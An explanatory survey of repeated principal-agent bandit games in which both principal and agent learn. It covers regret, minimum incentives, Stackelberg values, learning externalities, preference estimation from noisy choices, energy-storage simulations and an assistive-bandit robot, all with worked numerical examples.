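# Repeated principal-agent games in which both parties learn

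## What is a repeated principal-agent game, and what does it mean for both sides to learn?

A principal-agent game is a model from economics in which one party, the principal, wants something done but depends on what another party, the agent, chooses to do. The agent has its own preferences, so the principal offers money or some other reward to influence the choice. Examples include employers and employees, and brands that pay social media influencers to promote them. The influencer example comes from *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026).

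In a repeated game, the same two parties meet for T rounds. Repetition matters most when at least one of them starts out ignorant, because each round then yields data for the next. In *Incentivized Learning in Principal-Agent Bandit Games*, Scheid, Tiapkin and colleagues (2024) argue that economists have tended to neglect this learning and to assume that preferences, or at least the probability of each kind of preference, are common knowledge from the start. Their paper combines incentive design with the statistics of learning by trial and error.

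Often both parties have something to learn. *Principal-Agent Bandit Games with Self-Interested and Exploratory Learning Agents* (Liu and Ratliff, 2024) gives the example of an online shop that can find out what its customers like only from what they buy, so it sends them coupons for products they would otherwise pass over. The customers rarely know their own tastes across a big catalogue either, and they learn by buying. In *When the Agent Learns Too* (Dogan, Shen and Aswani, 2023), an electricity utility pays a company that pools household batteries to reserve storage for the grid. Each side's earnings depend on the weather, demand and market prices, and neither knows at the outset what a given amount of storage will bring in on average.

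### One round of the game

The agent has K possible actions, called arms. When the agent takes arm a, the principal's average reward is θ(a) and the agent's is μ(a). In the basic model, these averages stay fixed for the whole game. A round in Liu and Ratliff's version goes as follows:

1. The principal announces an incentive for each arm. This is a payment, possibly zero, that the agent will receive if it takes that arm.
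2. The agent looks at the offers and takes one arm.
3. The arm produces two random rewards, one for each side, with averages θ(a) and μ(a).
4. The principal pays the incentive on the chosen arm. It sees which arm the agent took and what it earned itself, but not what the agent earned. The agent sees its own reward and updates its estimate of that arm.

In each round, the principal earns its reward minus the payment, and the agent earns its own reward plus the payment. Since the principal usually wants the agent to choose one particular arm, Scheid and colleagues let it offer a payment for a single arm and nothing for the others.

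How the agent decides in step 2 depends on what it knows. An informed agent knows each arm's true average, μ(a), and takes the arm with the highest μ(a) plus incentive. A greedy learner uses its running averages instead, so a few unlucky draws can make it choose the wrong arm. Other agents sometimes take an arm just to learn more about it.

Papers differ in small accounting details, which can matter when comparing their results. Dogan and colleagues, for instance, subtract every incentive the principal offered, including those on arms the agent did not take. This makes experiments more expensive, because their principal experiments by putting a random incentive on every arm at once.

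### Hidden preferences and hidden actions

Economists distinguish two kinds of information that a principal may lack. With hidden preferences, or adverse selection, the principal sees what the agent does but not some private fact about the agent that drives the choice. With hidden actions, or moral hazard, the principal sees a result but not what the agent did to produce it. Both can occur in the same job. *Learning to Incentivize Perfect-Knowledge Agents with Unobserved Rewards* (Dogan, Shen and Aswani, 2023) gives the example of an employer who may not know how productive an employee is (a hidden trait) or how much effort the employee puts in (a hidden action).

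The round described above is a game of hidden preferences. The principal sees which arm the agent chooses, so it can attach a payment to an arm, and the only thing it doesn't see is the agent's reward. Under moral hazard, the principal has to pay by results, and different actions can produce the same result. Dütting and colleagues give an example where the result is worth 0, 1 or 7 to the principal. Moderate effort costs the agent 1 and produces a 1 or a 7 with equal chance, while high effort costs 2 and produces a 7 five times out of six and a 1 otherwise. A principal that receives a 1 cannot tell which effort the agent made. Its best contract pays 3 for a 7 and nothing otherwise, which is just enough to make high effort as attractive to the agent as moderate effort. This leaves the principal 3.5 on average.

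### Bandits, exploration and regret

The standard model of learning by trial and error is the multi-armed bandit. The name comes from a gambler facing a row of slot machines, or one-armed bandits, that look alike but pay differently. In each round, an algorithm picks one arm and observes only that arm's reward. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, gives the example of a news website that picks a headline for each visitor and observes whether the visitor clicks on it, but not whether they would have clicked on a different one.

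The central tension is therefore between exploration, which means taking an arm to learn about it although another looks better now, and exploitation, which means taking the arm that looks best on current evidence. An algorithm that only exploits can settle permanently on a worse arm. Suppose arm 1 always pays 0.5, while arm 2 pays 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise pays nothing, so arm 2 is better by 0.1 on average. A player that tries each arm once and then always takes the one with the higher average payoff so far has a 40% chance of getting zero from arm 2. If that happens, it never tries arm 2 again and loses an average of 0.1 in every later round.

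Regret puts a number on such losses. It is the total reward by which a player falls short of a stated benchmark. Donahue, Immorlica and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Decentralized Learning on Player Utilities in Stackelberg Games*, define it for any benchmark payoff β per round:

Regret(T) = T × β − E[r(1) + r(2) + … + r(T)]

Here r(t) is what the player earns in round t, and E is the average over all the randomness in the game. For a lone bandit player, β is normally the average reward of the best arm, but the choice is much less obvious with two players. Some measures also change the comparison itself. Swap regret is what a player would have gained by replacing one action with another wherever it occurred, and policy regret accounts for how the other side would have reacted to a different policy.

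Theorists mostly care about how fast regret grows with T. The table takes the constant in front as 1.

| Regret of order | Total at T = 10,000 | Per round | Total at T = 1,000,000 | Per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √T | 100 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| T^(2/3) | about 464 | about 0.046 | 10,000 | 0.01 |
| T | 10,000 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1 |

With regret of order √T, making the game a hundred times longer cuts the loss per round to a tenth. Regret that grows more slowly than T is called sublinear, and the loss per round then tends to zero. With linear regret, of order T, the loss per round does not tend to zero, though it can be less than the full 1. In the slot-machine example, it averages at least about 0.04 (a 0.4 chance of losing 0.1), even over a million rounds.

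Two simple algorithms avoid that trap. One is epsilon-greedy, which picks a random arm with small probability ε and otherwise picks the arm with the best average so far. If ε stays constant, the random rounds alone make regret linear, and the usual remedy, as in the survey *Online Learning* (2018), is to shrink ε over time. One can also fix ε in advance based on the number of rounds, T. More exploration improves the estimates but uses more rounds on random arms. Foster and Rakhlin (2023) show in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* that the best balance sets ε proportional to T^(−1/3), up to a logarithmic factor, with regret of order T^(2/3).

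Epsilon-greedy keeps sampling arms that are plainly bad. The upper confidence bound algorithm, or UCB, adds to each arm's average a margin of error that narrows as the arm is played, then picks the arm with the highest total. If that arm is not good, its margin must have been wide, and playing it narrows the margin, so large mistakes cannot go on for long. Foster and Rakhlin prove that this method has regret of order √(KT), up to a logarithmic factor. They also prove that every algorithm has regret of about this size on some problem, so none can guarantee a much better rate than √T.

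### The minimum incentive

A principal faces this same tension with an extra step in between, because it cannot pull an arm itself and has to pay the agent to do it. The least it can pay is the minimum incentive:

m(a) = max{μ(1), …, μ(K)} − μ(a)

This is the agent's value for its favourite arm minus its value for the arm the principal wants. (Strictly, the principal adds a sliver more to break the tie.)

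Suppose a shopper values product A at 0.7 and product B at 0.4, while the shop earns 0.2 from A and 0.9 from B. The minimum incentive for B is 0.3, which leaves the shop with 0.6, compared with 0.2 if it does nothing. If the shop offers a coupon worth only 0.25, the shopper stays with A and the shop loses the 0.4 it could have gained. If the coupon is worth 0.5, the shopper takes B but the shop overpays by 0.2. Offering too little is the worse error here, so a principal unsure of μ has some reason to err on the generous side.

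With an informed agent, the principal's natural benchmark per round is the largest value of θ(a) − m(a). Substituting the formula for m(a) turns this into θ(a) + μ(a) minus a number that is the same for every arm. So a principal who knows everything and can pay wants the agent to choose the arm with the largest combined reward, which is B in the example (1.3 against 0.9).

The minimum incentive changes as the agent learns. Liu and Ratliff define it using the agent's current estimates, because the agent acts on those. Suppose a shopper's average value so far is 0.6 for A and 0.5 for B, and the average for B comes from a single purchase. A coupon worth just over 0.1 is then enough to get the shopper to buy B. If that purchase gives the shopper a value of only 0.1, which the shop does not observe, the average for B drops to 0.3 and the coupon needed for another purchase of B rises to just over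 0.3.

### Moving first: the Stackelberg value

In many two-sided learning problems, the principal doesn't pay the agent. It acts first, and the agent responds. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, with the principal as leader and the agent as follower. The Stackelberg value is what the leader earns when it chooses its best action, knowing that the follower will respond with its own best action.

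The table below comes from Donahue and colleagues, with a number replacing a small quantity they leave as a variable. Each cell lists the leader's average reward, then the follower's.

| | Follower plays b1 | Follower plays b2 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays a1 | 0.6, 0.1 | 0.2, 0.2 |
| Leader plays a2 | 0.5, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.4 |

The leader's largest reward, 0.6, is in the top left cell, but the leader cannot get it. If the leader plays a1, the follower prefers b2 (0.2 against 0.1) and the leader gets 0.2. If the leader plays a2, the follower prefers b1 and the leader gets 0.5. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.5, from a2. To work this out, the leader has to know the follower's rewards as well as its own, or discover by trial how the follower responds, and the follower has to know which response is best.

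The game with payments has the same structure, with the list of incentives as the leader's action. In the shop example, the Stackelberg value is the 0.6 that the shop nets on product B.

### Externalities, and who is learning what

An externality is a cost or benefit that one party's action brings to another and that no price passes back to the party that caused it. Common examples are factory smoke, which is harmful, and vaccination, which is helpful. Learning produces externalities too. If the leader in the table plays a2 and the follower tries b2 once to learn its value, the follower loses 0.2 and the leader loses 0.1. A self-interested follower ignores the leader's loss when deciding how much to experiment. Similarly, if the leader tries a1 to see how the follower responds, the leader loses 0.3 and the follower loses 0.4. Dogan and colleagues use the term "sequential externality" for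 such effects between players who take turns.

How much of this goes on depends on who is ignorant of what, and there are three cases.

- Only the principal learns: the agent knows its own average rewards, and the principal knows neither the agent's nor its own.
- Only the agent learns: the principal knows what each outcome is worth to it, and the agent has to find out by trial what its own actions are worth.
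- Both learn: neither side knows either set of averages at the start, and each sees only its own rewards as the game goes on.

Scheid and colleagues study the first case, as do Dogan and colleagues in their paper on perfect-knowledge agents. This case is the easiest to reason about because an informed agent's choice always reveals whether an offer was high enough. Lin and Chen (2025) study the second, in which the principal knows its own payoffs and the agent runs a learning algorithm with sublinear regret.

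The third case is the newest and the hardest. Liu and Ratliff study it with payments, as do Dogan and colleagues in *When the Agent Learns Too*. The agent may refuse a coupon because the offer is too low, because it misjudges the product, or because it is experimenting. Donahue and colleagues study a game without payments in which both sides still have to learn. In the stricter of their two versions, the leader does not see which action the follower took.

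## How does one side's learning impose costs on the other?

Dogan and colleagues call the sequential externality "two-sided" when both players are learning, because each player's learning creates problems for the other. An agent that does not yet know its own rewards makes choices that cost the principal money. The incentives the principal offers change from round to round, which makes it harder for the agent to work out its best choice.

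The effects in this section arise only because somebody is still learning. Most externalities would exist even if everyone involved were fully informed. *Learning to Mitigate Externalities* (Scheid, Capitaine and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a firm whose pollution reduces another firm's production.

An externality can exist between the principal and the agent even though payments already pass between them, because the principal can pay only for a pull of an arm. It cannot buy accurate estimates from the agent, and it may not know that the estimates are wrong.

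### An example with two arms

Suppose every pull of an arm either succeeds or fails for each side, and a success is worth 1. The average rewards are then the chances of success:

| | Agent | Principal | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Arm B | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.1 |

An informed agent chooses B for an incentive of 0.2 (plus a tiny amount, ignored from here on). The principal keeps 0.5, and the agent gets 0.6, the same as it would get from A.

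Now suppose the agent is a greedy learner that has tried each arm four times. A succeeded three times and B once, so it estimates their success rates at 0.75 and 0.25. This combination comes up about 12% of the time. The minimum incentive for B is now 0.5, which leaves the principal with 0.2, no better than if it had paid nothing and let the agent take A.

### Wrong choices cost the principal at once

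The principal doesn't see these estimates. Suppose it offers 0.3 for B. An informed agent would accept, because B plus the payment is worth 0.7 on average against 0.6 for A, and the principal would keep 0.4. The learning agent instead estimates 0.55 for B plus the payment and 0.75 for A, so it takes A. The agent loses 0.1 by refusing, and the principal loses 0.2. Since the agent ignores the principal's loss, it will put less effort into getting its estimates right than would be best for the two combined.

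Such refusals are common early in the game. Across all possible results of four pulls of each arm, the agent would turn down an offer of 0.3 about 32% of the time and an offer just above 0.2, which an informed agent always accepts, about 59% of the time.

The problem gets worse when the principal pays barely enough to make B the agent's better choice. With an incentive of 0.21, B is worth 0.61 to the agent and A is worth 0.6. If the agent wrongly picks A, it loses only 0.01 on average, while the principal loses 0.29. The small incentive therefore makes mistakes more likely, and the principal bears nearly all of the loss.

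One side's learning can harm the other even in games without payments. In the Stackelberg game from Donahue and colleagues in the previous section, the follower's two responses to a1 differ by 0.4 for the leader but only by δ for the follower, and δ can be arbitrarily small. If δ is 0.001, a wrong response lowers the leader's payoff by 400 times as much as the follower's. Smaller differences also take longer to detect, so the follower may keep making the mistake for much of the game.

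### Wrong choices mislead the principal

A principal that assumes the agent is informed will conclude from the refusal of 0.3 that the agent values A over B by more than 0.3, when the true difference is 0.2. A refusal of 0.49 would do more harm. The principal gains from inducing B only if the incentive is below 0.5, so it might permanently stop offering incentives for B and lose 0.3 in every remaining round.

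The refusal is, however, good evidence of what the agent currently believes. *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (Petriconi, Menet and Vernade, 2026) argues that, without additional information, an observer can learn only a learner's beliefs about rewards from its actions. The paper studies learners that choose at random but favour the arms that look better, so the choice probabilities indicate how much better the learner thinks one arm is than another. Once the learner has settled on one arm, the observer can no longer infer its beliefs this way, because many different beliefs would produce the same behaviour.

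To set today's incentive, the principal needs to know the agent's current beliefs. To plan the rest of the game, it needs to know the agent's true average rewards, because the agent's estimates will move towards them on any arm it keeps taking. Dogan and colleagues find that their estimator of the agent's rewards becomes reliable only after the agent has had time to learn. The principal has to wait longer when the agent is more error-prone.

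In the game with payments, the principal at least sees which arm the agent took, so it can keep a clean average of its own rewards for each arm. Without that information, the agent's experiments can mislead the principal about its own rewards too. Donahue and colleagues show this with an algorithm called explore-then-commit, which tries each action a set number of times and then sticks with the one that has the highest average. In their example, each cell gives the leader's average reward and then the follower's:

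| | Follower plays b1 | Follower plays b2 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays a1 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.2, 0 |
| Leader plays a2 | 0.5, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.2 |

Both players use explore-then-commit, and the leader finishes exploring first. While the leader explores, the follower is still alternating between b1 and b2, so the leader averages about 0.4 from a1 and 0.45 from a2, and commits to a2. The follower later settles on b1. The leader then earns 0.5 a round instead of the 0.6 it would have earned from a1, and the follower gets 0.3 instead of the 0.4 it could have had. The leader's averages were accurate when it collected them, but the follower's behaviour then changed.

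Exploration can also help an observer. If nobody pays it, an informed agent takes A in every round, and an onlooker learns only that the agent prefers A. A learner that tries B for a while before giving up also reveals something about how much worse B is, because a small difference takes longer to notice than a large one. Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, use the timing of such choices to estimate how much worse each arm is. They prove that the estimates approach the true values as the game gets longer for two standard families of algorithms, one of them UCB.

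This does not contradict Petriconi and colleagues, because the observer here also knows which algorithm the learner is using. The observer's precision also depends on how often the learner tried the arm, and halving the smallest achievable error takes about four times as many tries. Some exploration reveals nothing about the size of the difference. For example, an explore-then-commit learner tries every arm for a preset number of rounds regardless of what it earns. A principal that can pay needs this help less, since it can measure an informed agent's preferences directly by varying its offers.

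### The minimum incentive keeps moving

With an informed agent, the principal can search for the minimum incentive once and use it for the rest of the game. Liu and Ratliff point out that this fails when the agent is learning, because the agent's estimates change during and after the search. The search itself contributes to the change, since the agent pulls an arm after every test offer.

In the two-arm example, when the agent refuses the offer of 0.3, it pulls A a fifth time. If that pull succeeds, the estimate for A rises to 0.8 and the minimum incentive for B rises from 0.5 to 0.55. If it fails, the estimate drops to 0.6 and the minimum incentive to 0.35. Either way, the 0.5 that the principal was trying to find is no longer the minimum.

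Suppose the principal had offered 0.5 and the agent had taken B. B succeeds with a 40% chance, which raises the estimate for B to 0.4 and lowers the cost of getting the agent to take B next time to 0.35. If B fails, the estimate falls to 0.2 and the cost rises to 0.55. That is more than the principal gains from B over A, so the principal would rather let the agent take A.

These jumps shrink as the agent gains experience. After 99 pulls of an arm, the next result can move the average by at most 0.01. But the errors do not cancel out across the possible histories. After four pulls of each arm, the minimum incentive for B is about 0.26 on average, compared with the true 0.2. When the agent underrates B, the principal must pay the whole difference. When the agent overrates B enough to prefer it to A, the incentive stops at zero because the principal cannot charge the agent.

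### Payments decide what the agent learns

In the earlier lucky case, B succeeds and the agent's estimate of it rises to 0.4. That estimate is exactly right, but B still costs the principal 0.35 because the agent overrates A at 0.75. As long as the principal keeps paying for B, the agent never takes A and so never corrects its estimate of A, and the principal overpays by 0.15 in every round.

The principal could stop paying for a while and let the agent go back to A. Sixteen more pulls would lower the estimate for A to 0.63 on average, and the incentive for B to 0.23. The principal would give up 0.15 in each of those rounds, or 2.4 in total, and then save 0.12 each time it pays for B, so it would recover the 2.4 after 20 payments. Liu and Ratliff use a similar idea in an algorithm where the principal deliberately has the agent keep sampling arms that look bad.

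A single payment can have a permanent effect. *Incentive Design for Adaptive Agents* (Chen, Kung and colleagues, 2011) describes an agent that initially values the principal's target action at 2 and another action at 3. Whichever action it tries first turns out to be worth 10. The principal can offer up to 2 per round. If it pays in the first round, the agent tries the target, discovers that it is worth 10 and keeps choosing it without payment. If the principal waits one round, the agent discovers the other action instead, and an incentive of 2 will never be enough to make it switch.

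Chen and colleagues also consider whether the principal should pay for other actions so that the agent becomes disappointed with them sooner. They prove that this never helps when the budget per round is fixed. The agent tries the better-looking actions anyway, so the principal does best to put the whole budget on its target and wait. Their principal wants the target chosen as soon or as often as possible and gains nothing from unspent money, so it has no use for the kind of pause that would save money in the two-arm example.

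Incentives can also make the agent's current choice harder. In Dogan and colleagues' algorithm, the principal sometimes experiments with random incentives. Some of these make two arms almost equally attractive to the agent, so a small error in its estimates is enough to make it choose the worse one. At other times the principal offers a calculated incentive with a safety margin, which makes the difference in attractiveness larger.

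Dogan and colleagues bound the probability that an agent which is not exploring picks the wrong arm in round t. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound shrinks like 1/t when the principal offers calculated incentives and like 1/t^(1/4) when it experiments with random ones. At round 10,000, these are 0.0001 and 0.1. The agent therefore has a weaker guarantee against mistakes while the principal experiments, but these are upper limits, not measured error rates, so the real difference may be much smaller.

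### When the agent's mistake helps the principal

If the agent's luck is reversed, A succeeds in one of four pulls and B in three of four. This result is about a fifth as likely as the original one. The agent then estimates 0.25 for A and 0.75 for B, and chooses B without any payment. As it keeps choosing B, its estimate for B drifts down towards 0.4. The chance that this estimate ever drops below 0.25 is only about 4%, so the agent will probably never go back to A.

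The principal now gets 0.7 a round instead of the 0.5 it would get with an informed agent, and the agent gets 0.4 instead of 0.6. The principal has no reason to correct the mistake, since doing so would lower its payoff by 0.2 a round.

The table puts the cases side by side. All the earnings are true averages per round.

| Agent's estimates (A, B) | Principal's offer for B | Arm taken | Principal | Agent | Total |
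|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.4 (correct) | 0.2 | B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| 0.75, 0.25 | 0.3 | A | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.75, 0.25 | 0.5 | B | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 0.75, 0.4 | 0.35 | B | 0.35 | 0.75 | 1.1 |
| 0.25, 0.75 | 0 | B | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.1 |

The payment cancels out of the total, which depends only on which arm is chosen. So the agent's ignorance destroys value only when it leads to the wrong arm, as it does when the agent refuses 0.3. In the other rows, it only changes how the total is split. An agent that overrates A can profit from its mistake, because the principal has to pay more to move it off A. Dogan and colleagues note that an agent could fake such preferences to get more money, and that a principal who sees only the agent's choices has no way to prevent this.

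The same kind of error can therefore hurt or help the principal, depending on which arm the agent overrates. A principal that pays the agent 0.35 to choose B throughout the game falls further behind its informed-agent benchmark every round, even though the players' combined reward is as high as possible.

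## Can the principal infer preferences from choices that may be mistakes?

A principal that sees only the agent's choices can learn how much the agent truly prefers one arm to another, provided the agent's mistakes become rare quickly enough. *Estimating and Incentivizing Imperfect-Knowledge Agents with Hidden Rewards* (Dogan, Shen and Aswani, 2023) proves this for the game with payments, without requiring the agent to use a particular learning algorithm. But the guarantee is weak because it allows the principal's regret to grow almost as fast as the number of rounds.

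The principal cannot infer from the agent's choices how high its rewards are overall, because the agent would choose the same arms if every arm were worth 0.1 more to it. Dogan and colleagues therefore set the value of arm 1 to zero and estimate only how much better or worse the other arms are. These differences are all the principal needs, since the minimum incentive is itself a difference in value between two arms.

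### Finding the preferences that best fit the choices

Suppose the principal guesses that each arm a is worth d(a) more to the agent than arm 1. In some past round it offered an incentive π(a) on each arm, and the agent took arm c. If the guess is right and the agent made no mistake, then d(c) + π(c) is at least as large as the same sum for any other arm. Otherwise there is a shortfall, called slack:

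slack = max over a of [d(a) + π(a)] − [d(c) + π(c)]

The principal picks the guess with the smallest total slack over all past rounds. Finding this guess is a linear programme (minimising a sum subject to linear inequalities), which standard software can solve.

In the two-arm example from the previous section, the only unknown is how much more the agent values A than B. The true gap is 0.2. Suppose the agent refuses offers of 0.10, 0.15 and 0.30 for B, and accepts offers of 0.25 and 0.40. No gap fits all five choices, because refusing 0.30 implies a gap of at least 0.30 and accepting 0.25 implies a gap of at most 0.25. The other three choices fit any gap from 0.15 to 0.40, so they add no slack for guesses in that range.

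| Guessed gap | Slack from refusing 0.30 | Slack from accepting 0.25 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (true) | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.35 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Any guess from 0.25 to 0.30 has the minimum slack of 0.05, so a single mistaken refusal has pulled the estimate above the truth. If the agent then accepts an offer of 0.22, the best guesses fall to between 0.22 and 0.25.

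### Random offers and the waiting time

A principal that always offers 0.5 for B, and always sees the agent accept, learns only that the gap is at most 0.5. If the true gap is 0.2 and the principal guesses 0.35, it needs to make an offer between 0.2 and 0.35 to rule out its guess. An agent with accurate estimates will accept that offer, but would refuse it if the gap were 0.35.

The principal doesn't know the agent's true preferences, so in some rounds it draws a random incentive for every arm from a range wide enough to make any arm the agent's best choice. Dogan and colleagues prove that if a guess is wrong by β for some arm, each random round increases the guess's slack by at least a constant times β³ on average. This bound is conservative, since with two arms the average increase is of order β². The chance that an offer lands between the guessed and true values is proportional to β, and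 the average slack when it does is about β/2.

The agent's mistakes work against the principal by adding slack to the true values. Dogan and colleagues assume that the probability of a wrong choice in round t is at most

k √(log 2t) / √t

where k is at least 1 and is larger for a more error-prone agent. At round 10,000, this allows a mistake about 3% of the time if k is 1 and about 31% of the time if k is 10.

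They call this assumption mild and prove that an epsilon-greedy agent satisfies it against their principal if it explores with probability proportional to 1/√t. But the standard tuning of epsilon-greedy, which explores with probability of order T^(−1/3), violates the assumption for any fixed k once the game is long enough.

The bound guarantees nothing until it drops below 1, because a higher bound allows the agent to be wrong every time. It drops below 1 at round 2 if k is 1, round 14 if k is 2, round 142 if k is 5 and round 729 if k is 10, so the waiting time grows slightly faster than k². Even then, the principal has to experiment often enough to outweigh the agent's mistakes. By round t, those mistakes can add slack of order √t (ignoring logarithms) to the true values, so the number of random rounds has to grow faster than √t.

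One step of the proof assumes that the agent's mistakes in different rounds are independent. But a real learner that overrates an arm will tend to repeat the mistake until new results correct it, so its errors would average out less reliably than the proof assumes.

### How the safety margin leads to T^(11/12)

The principal's algorithm works as follows:

1. In the first K rounds, it offers the maximum incentive on each arm in turn, so that the agent tries every arm once.
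2. In each later round t, it offers random incentives on all arms with probability of order t^(−(1/2 − w)). The number w lies between 0 and 1/4, and a larger w means more experiments.
3. In the remaining rounds, it estimates the agent's preferences with the linear programme and its own rewards with simple averages. It then targets the arm that looks most profitable after payment. It offers the estimated minimum incentive for that arm plus a buffer of order t^(−w/3), and nothing for the other arms.

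The size of the buffer depends on how two sources of slack compare. By round t there have been about t^(1/2 + w) random rounds, so a guess that is wrong by β has accumulated slack of at least order β³ t^(1/2 + w). The agent's mistakes may have given the true values slack of order √t. The principal can be confident of rejecting the wrong guess only when its slack is larger than that of the true values, which requires β to be above t^(−w/3). Smaller errors may remain in the estimate, so the buffer has to cover them.

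Adding up the losses over T rounds, and ignoring constants and logarithms, gives:

| Source of loss | Order of the total | With w close to 1/4 |
|---|---|---|
| Buffer added to calculated offers | T^(1 − w/3) | T^(11/12) |
| Random incentives | T^(1/2 + w) | T^(3/4) |
| Agent's mistakes when offers are calculated | T^(1/2) | T^(1/2) |
| Principal targeting the wrong arm | T^(1/2) | T^(1/2) |
| Waiting time | fixed | fixed |

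The buffer contributes the largest term in the regret bound, so the bound is only slightly better than linear. The average loss per round shrinks like T^(−1/12), so halving it takes 4,096 times as many rounds. If regret were of order √T, halving the average loss would take four times as many.

More experiments would allow a smaller buffer. The two largest losses would balance at T^(7/8) if w could be 3/8, but the agent's learning prevents this. In rounds with random offers, the bound on the agent's mistakes shrinks only as t^(−1/4). Multiplying this by the probability of a random round gives t^(−(3/4 − w)), which stays within the assumed rate of t^(−1/2) only if w is at most 1/4.

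For an agent that knows its own rewards, *Repeated Principal-Agent Games with Unobserved Agent Rewards and Perfect-Knowledge Agents* (Dogan, Shen and Aswani, 2023) proves a much lower regret bound, of order √T up to a logarithmic factor. Such an agent always chooses correctly, so a single choice that contradicts a guess about its rewards rules that guess out. The principal can keep every set of reward values that fits all the choices so far, and fewer remain as the game goes on. When the agent can be wrong, a contradiction is only weak evidence, and the principal has to gather many of them. Part of the difference between √T and T^(11/12) comes from the method behind the T^(11/12) bound and its cautious analysis, since later algorithms for learning agents do much better.

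The principal can sometimes learn faster than this from noisy responses. *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design* (Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) studies a planner that learns several agents' private costs while setting their incentives. The planner's estimation error shrinks like t^(−1/2), compared with about t^(−1/12) for the buffer above. But these agents know their own costs and respond with an equilibrium of the game between them. They also choose from a continuous range of actions, so the planner can see how far an incentive moved them, which it could not see from a choice between a few arms.

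### The energy-storage simulations

Dogan and colleagues test their algorithm on the game between the electricity utility and the company that pools batteries. Each round is an hourly session, and each arm is a range of storage capacity that the company can reserve for the grid. They simulate games with 5 and 10 arms, lasting from 1,000 to 40,000 rounds, and run each setting five times.

The simulated company uses epsilon-greedy, exploring in every round until about round 100 and with probability 10/√t after that. The utility sets w to 1/5 and offers random incentives in every round until about round 214, and with probability 5/t^0.3 after that.

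In these runs, the utility's estimates ended up close to the company's true average profits with either number of arms. The utility's payments moved closer to those of a fully informed principal as the games got longer, though this was harder with 10 arms. Total regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds, as the theory predicts.

The experiments were nevertheless very expensive, as one can work out from the average profits in the paper. With five arms, a fully informed utility keeps $16 a round after paying the company $10 to move off its favourite arm, and would keep $15 if it paid nothing. A random incentive ranges from a charge of $20 to a payment of $60, so the average is a payment of $20. Dogan and colleagues count the offers on all five arms as a cost, so each random round costs the utility $100 on average.

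A game of 40,000 rounds has about 11,800 random rounds, which cost nearly 1.2 million in incentives. The fully informed utility earns only 640,000 in the whole game. A utility that never offered incentives would earn only about 40,000 less than that, so in this example it would do far better by not trying to learn.

The buffer is also impractical as written because its formula includes a constant that grows exponentially with the number of arms. For the five-arm simulation, the constant is more than a trillion dollars for any k, and the buffer is still that large at round 40,000. Payments in the simulation could not exceed 60, so the simulated utility must have used a smaller buffer or capped its offers. The T^(11/12) bound therefore describes how regret eventually grows, but not how much a principal would lose in a game of realistic length.

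### An agent that hides its preferences

So far, the agent has chosen honestly, always either acting on its current estimates or exploring. But it could fake its preferences by refusing good offers to get better ones. Economists call the extra profit an agent makes from its private information an information rent.

In the two-arm example, an informed agent is willing to take B for 0.2. If it refuses every offer below 0.45, the principal's estimate will approach 0.45, and the agent will gain 0.25 in each round that it is paid to take B. To maximize its gain, the agent has to know that B is worth 0.5 more than A to the principal. If it refuses every offer below 0.6, the principal will stop paying for B and the agent will gain nothing.

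Dogan and colleagues argue that most agents in their applications would not know enough about the principal to do this well, and that their algorithm keeps payments as low as possible given whatever rent the agent takes. But the regret bound does not cover an agent that does this. The agent refuses random offers between 0.2 and 0.45, which it would truly prefer to accept. These refusals count as mistakes, and they happen more often than the assumption allows. Measured against the true preferences, the principal loses a further 0.25 in almost every round, so its regret is linear.

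### Helping someone who is still learning

An agent has no reason to mislead a partner that shares its goal. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a robot that tries to maximise a person's rewards while the person is still learning what they like. In each round, the person suggests an arm, the robot pulls that arm or a different one, and only the person sees the reward.

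Suppose first that the person knows which arm is best but sometimes suggests another one by accident. If the robot pulls whichever arm the person has suggested most often, its expected total regret stays below a fixed limit, however long the game lasts.

The same strategy can fail if the person is a greedy learner. After some bad luck with the better arm, the person suggests the worse one and the robot keeps pulling it, so neither gets the evidence that would correct the mistake. Chan and colleagues prove that the average loss per round can stay above zero forever in this case.

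Their remedy is for the robot to pull every arm from time to time, regardless of the suggestions, but less and less often. In the other rounds it pulls the most frequently suggested arm. The average loss then falls to zero in the long run, as long as the person most often suggests the arm with the best average so far.

Chan and colleagues find that the person who learns best alone is not necessarily the best partner for a robot. Their main example is win-stay, lose-shift, a rule for rewards that are either 1 or 0. The person suggests the same arm again after a 1 and switches to a random other arm after a 0. Someone who follows this rule alone keeps returning to bad arms and has linear regret. But a robot that knows the rule can work out every reward from whether the person repeats a suggestion or switches. The robot can then run the best available bandit algorithm on these rewards, so the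 pair does as well as an optimal learner that sees the rewards directly.

Chan and colleagues also trained neural networks to play the robot in games with four arms and 50 rounds. The table gives the change in the person's total reward when the robot helps. In the last column, the robot wrongly assumes that the person already knows the best arm and makes only occasional mistakes.

| How the person learns | Robot knows the person's rule | Robot assumes occasional slips |
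|---|---|---|
| Win-stay, lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Upper credible limit (a model of human choices, related to UCB) | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Epsilon-greedy | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Thompson sampling (picks each arm with the probability that it is best) | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Gittins index (close to optimal alone) | −0.71 | −1.50 |

The win-stay, lose-shift learner had a regret of 3.5 with the robot's help, almost as low as the 3.2 of the best unaided learner. The Gittins index learner did slightly worse with help because the robot was imperfectly trained, since the robot could have matched the unaided result by following every suggestion.

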